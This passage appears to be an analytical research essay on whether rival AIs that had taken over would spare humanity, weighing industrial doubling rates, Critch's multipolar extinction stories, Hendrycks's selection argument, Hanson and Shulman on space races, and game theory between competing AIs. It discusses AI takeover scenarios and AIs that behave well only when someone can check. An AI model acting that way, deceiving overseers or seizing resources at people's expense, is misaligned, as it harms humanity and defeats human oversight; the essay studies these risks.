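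Greenblatt's estimate would probably improve too, but by less. In his argument, an AI's main reason to spare people is trade, and a buyer is no more likely to exist when the AI has no rivals. Levin's estimate would change very little if he is right that AIs rarely defeat humanity without exterminating it.

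## Working out what sparing humans costs an AI with rivals

A dominant AI that delayed by a month would lose about 1 in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. An AI with rivals would also fall behind them, and that loss could be billions of times larger. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes an exception for an unstoppable industrial race in which sparing humans takes a substantial share of any one AI's resources. That share depends on how many doublings an AI misses while it protects people.

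### Pauses and steady expenses

Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every T, and one of them stops growing for a time d to keep people alive. When it starts again, its size as a share of its rival's is

2^(−d/T)

A month's pause leaves the AI 6 percent smaller than its rival if industry doubles every year, and half its rival's size if industry doubles every month. The ratio between them then stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate.

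Slight concern couldn't justify either loss. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its final share could pause for about 0.05 seconds if industry doubled every year, and for about 0.004 seconds if it doubled every month.

A small regular expense is very different. If an AI spends a billionth of its output on humans and reinvests the rest, it grows a billionth more slowly than a rival that spends nothing on them. By the time the rival has doubled 100 times, the AI has fallen behind by

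1 − 2^(−100 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 7 in 100 million

which is less than one part in 10 million. A hundred doublings would take both AIs far beyond the solar system, so competition would hardly punish an AI for spending this much on people.

At first, people need much more than a billionth of an AI's energy. Running sealed shelters for everyone, at a hundred times the power their bodies use, takes about four times as much energy as humanity uses today. A billionth of an AI's energy would cover that only after about 32 doublings from today's human energy use, but waste heat becomes dangerous after nine or ten. At nine doublings, the shelters would take about 0.8 percent of the AI's energy. That share halves with each further doubling, but the AI never makes up the growth it missed, so it stays smaller than its rival by the share the shelters took on the day they began, in this case 0.8 percent.

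The AI would also have to build the shelters. If that took a tenth of its output for one doubling time, as in the earlier example, it would end up about 7 percent smaller than its rival.

Leaving Earth habitable would set the AI back much further, because it would have to do seven or eight doublings in space that its rival could do on the ground. If each doubling took 13 percent longer in space, the AI would finish at a little over half its rival's size. If each took twice as long, it would finish at about 7 percent of its rival's size. These ratios are the same whether industry doubles every month or every year, because the delay grows in proportion to the doubling time. Greenblatt thinks doing more of the growth in space would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. With yearly doubling, a one-year delay would leave it at half its rival's size, and a three-year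 delay would leave it at an eighth.

| What the AI does | Size compared with an equal rival that does nothing for humans |
|---|---|
| Spends a billionth of its output for 100 doublings | Smaller by less than 1 part in 10 million |
| Runs shelters from the ninth doubling onwards | 0.8% smaller |
| Builds shelters with a tenth of its output for one doubling time | About 7% smaller |
| Leaves Earth habitable, with doublings 13% slower in space | A little over half the size |
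| Leaves Earth habitable, with doublings twice as slow in space | About 7% of the size |

Greenblatt's exception therefore clearly applies to a habitable Earth. It applies to shelters only if a loss of 7 or 8 percent counts as substantial. Either way, that loss is millions of times more than an AI with only slight concern for humans would accept.

### How fast automated industry could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, he replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole economy could reproduce its own equipment.

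He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years at today's production costs.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are of little use without workers to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit. In Binder's example, a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) more cautiously estimates that a stock of robots would take six months to earn enough to double itself.

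An economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential part. If power stations need a year to produce enough to replace themselves and everything that goes into them, the economy can't double much faster than once a year. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* had expected the bottleneck to be advanced chip manufacturing, but still thought fast growth was likely.

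Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at about a year in *The industrial explosion* (2025), for robot factories that use current physical technology but need no human thought or labour. They expect an earlier stage in which AIs direct human workers. They estimate that this could double what each worker produces, triple that through better management, and double the number of manual workers, raising physical output about tenfold overall.

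The first years would be slower. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output, and producers can't go much beyond current trends until they build new factories.

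Later growth could be much faster than Binder's figure, because he assumes no new technology. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, so physics allows very fast copying. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for industry that doubles every week.

| Doubling time | Basis | How much smaller a month's pause leaves an AI than its rival |
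|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Robot production today (Epoch AI) | 2% |
| 20 months | Automated economy reinvesting half its output (Binder) | 3% |
| 1 year | Automated economy reinvesting everything (Binder) | 6% |
| 6 months | Robots paid for out of their own earnings (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 11% |
| 1 month | Illustration | 50% |
| 1 week | Case discussed by Forethought | 95% |

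These are estimates of what industry could do. According to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, most economists think AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. What is possible matters more for AIs that have already taken over and want to expand, because human laws and consumers no longer hold them back.

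If the slower estimates are right, rivals also have more time. If industry doubled once a year, waste heat would take about a decade to become dangerous, leaving AIs years to negotiate or gradually build shelters. If it doubled every week, they would have about two months.

### When an early lead lasts

Falling behind matters much more if the AI can never catch up. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon. A loss of a few percent may decide which AI survives if the larger one can use its advantage to seize the smaller one's factories. But if attacking is much harder than defending, the smaller AI keeps what it has.

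A delay could matter even more in a race for unclaimed territory. Suppose two AIs send out spacecraft with the same top speed, and whichever reaches a star first keeps it. An AI that launches a month after its rival would reach every star a month after it, so it could lose nearly all the stars rather than half of them. It would get a large share only if its rival couldn't send enough spacecraft to claim them all.

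But a lead doesn't always last. An AI with secure territory can fill it later, so by pausing it loses only what it would have produced in the meantime. An AI can also catch up by growing faster. If it is half its rival's size but its doubling time is 10 percent shorter, it draws level by the time the rival has doubled nine times. A paused AI could also use the time to develop better machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that biological evolution can't trade a large short-term loss for faster replication later, but planners running an industry can. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian countries might lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

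An AI that is far ahead can give up some growth to spare humans and still keep a lead. If both AIs double in size every year, one that is four times its rival's size would still be 3.8 times as large after pausing its growth for a month. If they double every month, it would be only twice as large, and a second month's pause would leave the two level. So a temporary lead protects people only if it is long compared with the doubling time and the AI is confident enough in it to give up part of it.

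### When one rival can undo the others' restraint

An AI could limit its own industry to keep Earth habitable and still fail, because its rivals share the same oceans and air. Suppose ten AIs have industries of equal size on Earth, and nine of them move their growth into space before the heat becomes dangerous. The tenth would need only another 3.3 doublings to produce as much heat alone as all ten would have produced. Moving the other nine's growth into space would therefore give people a little over three more years if industry doubled every year, or about a hundred days if it doubled every month.

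The number of AIs can therefore matter as much as what each one wants. Suppose, as a generous assumption, that each of ten AIs independently has an 85 percent chance of actually sparing Earth, which is Greenblatt's figure for having at least a small motive to keep people alive. If any one of them can ruin the planet, it survives only if all ten spare it:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

If any one of them can protect it from all the others, it is lost only if none of the ten tries:

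1 − 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 0.999999994

With the same ten AIs and the same attitudes, people's chance of surviving is either 20 percent or nearly 100 percent, depending only on whether Earth is easier to ruin or to protect.

| AIs' attitudes | Chance Earth survives if any one AI can ruin it | Chance Earth survives if any one AI can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs, independent | 72% | 98% |
| Ten AIs, independent | 20% | Nearly 100% |
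| Ten AIs, with an even chance that they all share one attitude | 52% | 92% |
| Ten AIs that always share one attitude | 85% | 85% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If developers train many AIs on similar data, or if most of the AIs are copies of a few models, then probably either most of the AIs will care about humans or most won't. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one unusual situation can make similar AI agents all fail at once, and that people may then mistake the agents' agreement for confirmation. Correlation makes it less likely that some AIs care while others don't. That helps people if any single AI can ruin Earth, since one uncaring AI among nine caring ones could do so, but it hurts them if any single AI can protect Earth, since one caring AI would be enough.

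Protecting the oceans and the atmosphere is closer to the case in which any AI can cause ruin. Heat and pollution spread everywhere, so an AI that wanted to stop them would have to stop every rival that produced them. Shelters and uploads are closer to the case in which one AI can save people by itself, since it could keep them alive underground or on its own computers even if its rivals boiled the oceans. It would still have to reach people before they died and defend them afterward. If several AIs cared about humans, each would be better off if another did the work of saving them.

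The 85 percent is also too high, because a small motive wouldn't lead an AI to give up 7 percent of its position. Greenblatt's 30 percent for a large motive covers anything above one part in a thousand, so many of those motives would still be too weak. Even if they were all strong enough, the chance that ten independent AIs would all spare a shared Earth would be about 6 in a million, but the chance that at least one would build shelters would be 97 percent. So if the AIs varied enough, competition could destroy Earth and still leave people alive in shelters.

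### Critch's account of extinction through automated industry

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how competition could kill everyone without any AI deciding to take over. He calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them, and it makes little difference who is in front.

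The main story in his *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that let the software run more of the business outcompete those that don't, so the others do the same. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without any company outside their network. People enjoy very cheap goods, and regulators can't keep track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harming humanity, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

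Critch retells the story in other versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more remains. He concludes that giving each AI strong preferences against human extinction would help, but that people would probably also have to reduce the competition itself.

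His fastest version is set among decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and hold money on their own. Three of them cover Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day, so a program that stopped for one day would fall to a sixth of its rivals' size. Yet the three agree to divide Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and one chooses not to exploit its lead, to avoid a conflict. After that, none of them needs to race for land, but each still expands as fast as it can to defend itself in case of war, and everyone still dies.

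#### The forecast and the part people play

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gives an 85 percent chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI. He attributes 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first AGI systems. The other 50 come from a later process in which people gradually hand over the economy and then die from pollution, lack of resources, war or some combination of these. On his figures, if humanity survives the first danger, it has a 77 percent chance (50/65) of dying from the second. He expects most of this second risk to arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after that.

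In the discussion under his 2021 post, Critch had put the chance of extinction this century through such a race to the bottom at 10 percent or more. Because 10 percent was a lower limit, it doesn't strictly conflict with the later 50 percent, but he gives no calculation connecting the two.

Critch divides industry into a machine economy, such as mining, construction and freight, and a human economy, such as healthcare, farming and education. He expects the machine economy to crowd out the human one because between 1 and 10 percent of people will tolerate this and grow more powerful as it happens. Some will be pursuing wealth or other short-term aims, some will dislike humanity, and some will see AIs as humanity's children or rightful successors. His argument doesn't depend on their AIs disobeying them. Critch says he has talked to hundreds of colleagues in AI, and he thinks more than 1 percent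 of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

Those conversations are weak evidence for a 50 percent forecast. People who say humanity doesn't deserve to survive may not act on it, and they would have to gain control of much of the economy against everyone else's wishes. Critch also co-founded a start-up that works on his proposed remedy, a stronger human economy with healthcare at its centre, though his concern about competition predates the company by several years.

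Binder's work supports one part of this argument, that competition makes it hard to sustain a choice to grow slowly. He thinks that if one US state banned the robots, investors would build in the next state, and that if the United States gave them up while China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industry. Even if both countries stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also covers this problem. But a country that automates and keeps its people alive gives up much less growth than one that refuses automation, which gives up nearly all of it.

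#### Objections to Critch

In his replies to the 2021 post, Christiano mainly objected that the companies in the story don't behave like companies whose AIs do what their owners want. An AI manager that served its shareholders would compete just as hard but give them the proceeds. It would also warn the board if the company was heading towards everyone's death. He asked why machines that could secure electricity and new factories for themselves would fail to secure food and oxygen for their owners. In his view, the story was about AIs that developers had failed to align.

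Critch answered that a board might tell its AI to stop checking in, because regular meetings made the company slower than its rivals. The AI would follow that instruction but make more and more decisions that the board would have disliked. Each board would want the others to slow down, but none would arrange a slowdown. Christiano replied that an AI that acts well only when someone can check, and that knows its actions will lead to its owners' deaths, is plainly misaligned. That seems right, but it doesn't make this scenario less likely if companies would deploy such an AI anyway.

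Their disagreement about the resources needed to preserve what humans value is more relevant to an AI that cares only slightly about them. Christiano thought the extra resources needed were so small that using them would not become a competitive disadvantage for an extremely long time. For example, he said that if someone reinvests 95 percent of their income while everyone else reinvests 99 percent, their share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his point. He added that taxes and wars usually redistribute far more than that.

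Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very little of an AI's resources in the long run. But he thought that ignoring human values could give a significant advantage early on, while several powers were still competing to grow. The two calculations above show how both can be right. In Christiano's example, an AI steadily spends a small amount of resources on humans, which hardly changes anyone's position. Pausing during rapid growth, however, can halve an AI's share before the long run begins. Christiano's argument works best if people mainly need a small, steady supply of resources, and Critch's works best if saving them means keeping industry off Earth while a rival builds there.

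Another commenter doubted that governments would let the race go so far. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. If an honest AI adviser told each government that everyone was about to die, a handful of governments would have the power and the motive to stop it. Critch's story therefore works only if the advisers are dishonest or wrong, or the governments lose their power before the danger is clear.

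An admiring reviewer of the post thought Critch portrayed the economy as too efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, customers can turn against a product, and not every firm adopts the best method immediately. Those delays would give people more time to react. They would matter much less among AIs that had already taken over, since these AIs would have no human customers to lose and could copy a rival's improvements quickly.

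## Judging whether competition removes slight concern over time

An AI that steadily spends a billionth of its output on people falls behind its rivals by less than one part in ten million over a hundred doublings of output. But that assumes its aims stay the same, and AIs will copy themselves, edit themselves and build successors. If the ones that ignore people multiply faster, concern for people could become rare even if no AI chooses to give it up.

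A contributor to an online discussion about whether AIs would be slightly kind set out the argument roughly like this:

1. There will soon be many AIs, and AIs that build other AIs. Some will care a bit more about humans than others do.
2. They will compete for resources.
3. AIs that are better at seizing resources, and more inclined to build successors that are good at it too, will come to outnumber the rest.
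4. Caring about humans for their own sake doesn't help an AI do either of these things.
5. After many generations, nearly all AIs will have whatever aims spread fastest in the early days, and those aims will shape the universe from then on.

The contributor expected very small amounts of caring to be especially likely to disappear. Christiano had argued the opposite, that kindness at such low levels takes too few resources for selection to work against it. He seems right about selection. But a very weak concern is easier to lose by accident, because a redesign could drop it without noticeably changing what the AI does.

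The contributor allowed for some exceptions. AIs might agree to stop competing, or one might gain a lead that kept growing. Patient AIs might also at first do whatever gained them the most resources, and act on their other aims much later.

### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will probably make the most influential AIs selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and developers already make many different AIs, base new ones on old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

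Hendrycks also refers to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z could be the share of its output that an AI spends on people, and w the factor by which it multiplies. A bar means an average over all AIs. The first term is selection, which is negative if AIs that spend more on people multiply less. The second term is imperfect copying, in which successors spend more or less than their predecessors.

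Suppose half of all AIs spend 1 percent of their output on people, the other half spend nothing, and copying is perfect. While the second group doubles, the first grows by a factor of 1.986, so average spending falls from 0.5 percent to about 0.498 percent. After 100 doublings, the first group still makes up a third of the total. That many doublings don't come close to eliminating even 1 percent spending, which is ten million times what slight concern would lead an AI to spend.

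Strict rules against harming humans may survive competition less well than small budgets for helping them. Hendrycks compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law would help it. An AI that refuses to kill anyone is limited in the same way as the first. Such a rule can make an AI give up a great deal, so competition would work strongly against the rule.

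Hendrycks thinks selection among AIs could be very fast, because an AI might change its own code thousands of times an hour and millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. But an AI that spends a little on people loses some growth each time its industry doubles, and editing its code more often doesn't increase that loss. Rapid editing matters mainly for the second term of the equation, because each edit could remove the AI's concern for people. Selection would speed up only if AIs competed directly for the same computers and the winner of each short round took some of the loser's share.

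Hendrycks cites history to argue that developers have already given up safety for performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models acquire abilities that their makers didn't plan. These examples show that competition has made AI harder to understand, but not less considerate. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and harmless partly because customers want that. But Hendrycks points out that an AI can win customers by merely appearing useful, and after a takeover there would be no customers to please.

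He also considers whether AIs might evolve altruism, as some animals have, but thinks the mechanisms behind it in nature are unlikely to help humans and may even backfire. Returning favours, for instance, protects only those who have favours to offer. He accepts, however, that enough global coordination could stop the competition that selection depends on.

### Companies and states that no longer need people

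Competition could also harm people without changing what any AI wants. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60 percent of the country's income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

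If AIs do the work, these reasons for looking after people weaken. Companies would automate to keep up with rivals, as in Critch's story, and a country that insisted on human soldiers might lose a war. People could try to use the state to protect their incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies made rich by AI would also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

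They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. For example, if people's incomes stayed the same while the economy and land prices doubled every year, then after ten years they could rent only about a thousandth as much land. If their incomes were instead a constant share of the economy, they could keep renting the same amount.

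*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, noting that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stopped while the economy still needed human workers, people would keep some of their bargaining power. An interruption after AIs could run everything would help people much less.

Everyone could stay alive under the milder outcome. The worse one could happen even if most AIs slightly wanted people to live, because no single AI sets the price of land. To keep people alive, the AIs that cared would have to give up money or land, and any that gave up a lot would fall behind the others.

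### Hanson's model of a race between the stars

The best-known model of selection in space comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), which predates this debate. Hanson used economic theory to work out how colonists would behave after spreading from star to star for a very long time. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but the colonists could just as well be AIs.

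In his model, a probe lands at a star, builds up industry there and launches more probes. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so the first to arrive keeps it. Technology has stopped improving. The colonists want different things, and each colony decides for itself when to launch, how fast its probes travel and how far they go. The average number of new colonies it could found, if it had no competition for stars, is

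G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered for launching probes, C the cost of each probe, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey.

At the very front of the wave, G, the number of a colony's probes that survive to found another colony, settles at 1. If G were 4, a colony could launch earlier or aim farther, lose more of its probes on the way, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until no colony can spread faster without its line dying out.

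That is why frontier colonists use up the resources they pass. If they had kept any for something else, colonists who used theirs to build faster or tougher probes would have overtaken them. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks, which burn too slowly to help it spread. Colonists who fall behind through bad luck still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down.

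Small delays add up in such a race. Suppose one group of colonists travels 50 light-years per journey at half the speed of light, and each colony needs 50 years at a star before it can launch the next journey. A second group does the same but spends one extra year at every star on something it values. When the first group has crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, it has made 2,000 journeys. The second group is 2,000 years late and more than 600 light-years behind, so its rivals have already claimed the good stars ahead of it.

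An aim that uses resources at every star, such as building a city there, would therefore disappear from the frontier. Keeping today's humans alive is different because they all live in one place. A colony thousands of light-years away would have no humans to look after, so it would be behind only by whatever time its ancestors lost to looking after them at the start.

In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson allows for some other aims. He says colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a tiny fraction of their resources at stars far from the front, because selection works only weakly against this. Those who stay at these stars can defend themselves, since conquering even a moderately developed star would take too many resources. He gives his whole forecast at least a 5 percent chance of describing at least 5 percent of humanity's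 descendants a million years from now.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, replied to Hanson in 2012 that colonists can keep up with the frontier without giving up their aims. He imagined two civilisations starting near each other at about the same time: the Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people who lead rich and happy lives. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts if they put off building what they wanted until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

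Until then, their probes have to carry nothing extra except an instruction. A probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Adding the Eudaimonians' aims might increase this by a billionth. The instruction could even be just to obey later orders. Since engines, fuel and shielding probably weigh far more than the data, Shulman estimated that the extra storage might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would fall less than four days behind the Locusts. Uneven gaps between stars or a collision with a meteorite would make far more difference.

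The expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can go, so the race ends before a handicap of one trillionth matters. Without that limit, even so small a handicap would eventually be too much, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them.

Shulman also thought the Eudaimonians could keep their aims from changing on the way. Living things make copying errors in every generation, but computers can compare several copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful change many orders of magnitude less likely.

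His last point is that the Locusts would waste more than the Eudaimonians. Locusts left behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching it, and they would never have a reason to stop. The Eudaimonians would do something similar, but only while it gained them more than it used up. As the reachable universe filled, the chances of success would shrink, and the Eudaimonians would stop long before burning the last stars.

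Hanson replied that this works for colonists who make up a large fraction of the first competitors, if they at first compete as aggressively as everyone else. He added that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter thought it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. A third worried that some probes' aims might still change, and that defending captured stars might use up everything the colonists had gained.

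#### Whether a race would burn everything

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) supports Shulman on how much a race would use up. If probes can travel between galaxies without stopping at every star, selection has far fewer generations to act on. Speed also takes few resources. By Sandberg's figures, one solar system's worth of matter, turned entirely into energy and probes, could send more than 5,000 tonnes to each of 10²² stars at about 96 percent of the speed of light. Beyond a certain speed, dust and radiation would destroy the probes, so using more resources to go faster would gain nothing.

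A participant in a later online discussion was less optimistic and offered a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of their combined effort. If a player spends c and its rival spends k, it ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c / (c + k)

Each does best by spending 0.25, half of what it has, when the other does the same. They then split the second galaxy equally, so neither gains an advantage from the effort. In the model, extra effort always wins a larger share. That stops being true for speed once probes travel as fast as they safely can, though it might still be true for warships. Even then, the half of a galaxy left after the race could support eight billion people many times over.

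But Sandberg also finds that a small early advantage can be decisive. If two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send faster probes to every target and take everything. A poorer group can sometimes win by gathering nearby resources first, but the richer group could do that too. Only the limit on safe probe speeds makes the two groups equal.

If both AIs reach that limit, chance can make up for a late start. Suppose each probe's arrival time varies randomly, with a standard deviation of a year. An AI that launches a month late would still arrive first at about 48 percent of the stars both target. With a standard deviation of a month, it would arrive first at 24 percent, and with no variation, it would not arrive first at any.

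### How much variation, copying error and time selection needs

In his later essay, Hanson says the evolutionary approach requires "enough" stability from one generation to the next, enough generations and enough variation, but he gives no numbers. The next table gives some numbers for AIs whose industries grow by doubling, assuming perfect copying and no agreement to stop competing.

| Ground that caring AIs lose at every doubling | Doublings until they fall from half of all industry to 1 percent | Doublings until they fall to half, if AIs without concern start with one millionth |
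|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a billion | 4.6 billion | 14 billion |
| 1 part in a million | 4.6 million | 14 million |
| 1 percent | About 460 | About 1,400 |
| 7 percent | About 63 | About 190 |
| 50 percent | About 7 | About 20 |

There isn't enough energy within reach for most of these doublings. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and by Ord's figures all the galaxies within reach give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Energy use could therefore double only about 110 times before it equalled that output. Energy sources better than starlight would add some doublings, but not thousands. For selection to reduce caring AIs from half of industry to 1 percent within 110 doublings, they would have to lose about 4 percent relative to the other AIs at each doubling.

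A one-time loss reduces the share of industry owned by AIs that care about people much less than a repeated loss does. If these AIs are half of all AIs, lose 7 percent of their size once by building shelters, and then grow as fast as the rest, they still own 48 percent of industry. If they lose half their size by keeping Earth habitable, they own a third. Concern for people would then disappear only through a war or a race that one side won outright, and either could happen without many generations of competition.

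Direct competition for computers could involve far more than 110 rounds. If caring AIs lost one part in a billion each round, they would fall from half the population to a third after about 700 million rounds. In a population of fewer than about a billion AIs, luck would matter more than a difference that small.

Copying errors could remove an AI's concern for people even if that concern were no disadvantage. Suppose each act of copying has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the instruction to care about people. After a billion generations, practically no lineage would still have the instruction. If the AI instead kept three separate copies of it and used the majority version each time it copied itself, the instruction would be lost only if two copies were corrupted in the same generation. The chance of that is about 3 in a trillion per generation, so after a billion generations 99.7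 percent of lineages would still care.

But these safeguards only protect an AI that copies itself. An AI that trains a more capable successor has to instill its aims in a new mind, which its own developers failed to do, and comparing files wouldn't reveal a mistake. The risk is greatest early on, while AIs are still improving quickly. Once technology has stopped advancing, as Hanson assumes it has, AIs could keep copying the same design.

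Competition can remove concern only if AIs differ in how much they have. If every AI has the same concern and copies it correctly, selection can't favor those with less. But perfect copying doesn't remove existing differences, so a few AIs without concern at the start would be enough for selection to remove it if they had a large advantage.

### Whether living humans can wait

Shulman's Eudaimonians can wait billions of years because the happy people they want don't exist yet. People alive now would die long before then. If industry on Earth doubled every month, waste heat would endanger them after about nine months. An AI that put off every aim except winning until the competition ended would act exactly like an indifferent AI during those months. The people it cared about would die, even though it would still care about them when the competition ended.

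The AI would also have to make the sacrifice when it has the fewest resources. A billionth of all the stars within reach is about 10 trillion stars, but a billionth of Earth's land is only 15 hectares. After nine doublings, a billionth of the AI's power is about 10 megawatts, which is little more than a thousandth of a watt for each of eight billion people. A human body needs 100 watts. Another contributor to the discussion of slightly kind AIs made the same point, that kindness is least likely at the beginning because it takes up the largest share of an AI's resources then.

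Uploading would let the AI postpone most of this. It could scan everyone, store the scans without running them, and give people new bodies or simulated lives once it had plenty of resources. The scans could stay near the Sun, so they wouldn't slow the AI's probes down. If industry doubled every month, the wait could end about two years after the heat became dangerous, because a billionth of the AI's power would then be enough to run shelters for everyone. The AI would need to keep its aims intact only for those two years, but it would also have to protect the scans from its rivals.

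By Greenblatt's test, this would save only the people who would accept it on reflection, and only if the AI eventually revived them.

The AI can't postpone the scanning itself. To finish within nine months, it would have to scan about 30 million people a day. If industry doubled once a year instead of once a month, the AI would have about nine years and could scan 2.4 million a day. Suppose scanning everyone took as much energy as the world now uses in a day. After nine monthly doublings, the AI would produce that much in about three minutes, and a delay that long would leave it about 1 part in 22,000 smaller than an equal rival. This is about 1/1,500 of what it would lose by building shelters. But an AI willing to give up only a billionth of its position would still refuse to scan people unless scanning took about 1/45,000 of the energy assumed here.

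## Judging whether competing AIs could agree to spare humans

An AI that helps people falls behind only if its rivals don't make the same effort. Two equal AIs that both wait a month are still equal afterwards, and together they have lost only the 1 in 60 billion that a dominant AI would have lost. AIs that would never spare humans on their own might therefore agree to do so together.

### A game between two AIs

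Suppose two AIs start with industries of equal size, and each can either hold back so that Earth stays habitable or use the planet for its own growth. People survive only if both hold back. If only one holds back, it ends up half its rival's size, as in the earlier estimate for a habitable Earth, and so has a third of all resources. Each AI values human survival as much as a billionth of all resources. The table shows what one AI gets in each case.

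| Its choice | The other holds back | The other uses Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 1/2, plus a billionth for human survival | 1/3 |
| Uses Earth | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both AIs prefer joint restraint to joint use, because they end up with equal halves either way and restraint also saves people. A month's delay reduces each AI's share by 1 in 120 billion of the total, and restraint would still be worthwhile for both if the delay lasted nearly ten years.

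Both AIs care enough about humans to want an agreement to spare them, but neither will spare them without one. Whatever its rival does, an AI gains a sixth of all resources by using Earth, and it values that gain about 170 million times as much as human survival. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Even a much stronger concern wouldn't be enough without trust. Let v be the value an AI places on human survival, and p the chance that its rival holds back. The AI holds back if

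p × v > 1/6

An AI that valued human survival at a fifth of all resources would still need to be 83 percent sure of its rival.

With slight concern, the agreement has to be almost perfectly reliable. Let x be the chance that the rival secretly breaks it, leaving this AI with a third of all resources instead of half. Compared with both using Earth, signing pays only if

(1 − x) / 1,000,000,000 > x / 6

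so x has to be below about 6 in a billion. An AI with slight concern would let everyone die rather than accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing a sixth of all resources to a cheat. It could accept a higher chance of cheating if it could catch the cheat early and lose less.

Building shelters puts less at stake. An AI that builds them alone ends up with 48.2 percent of all resources, about 7 percent less than its rival. If both contribute equally, neither falls behind. They could also contribute in instalments, so that an AI whose rival stopped contributing would lose only its latest instalment. To keep that loss below a billionth of all resources, they would need about 18 million instalments. Over a month, that would mean making seven a second and checking the other AI's at the same rate.

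### Conditions for escaping competition

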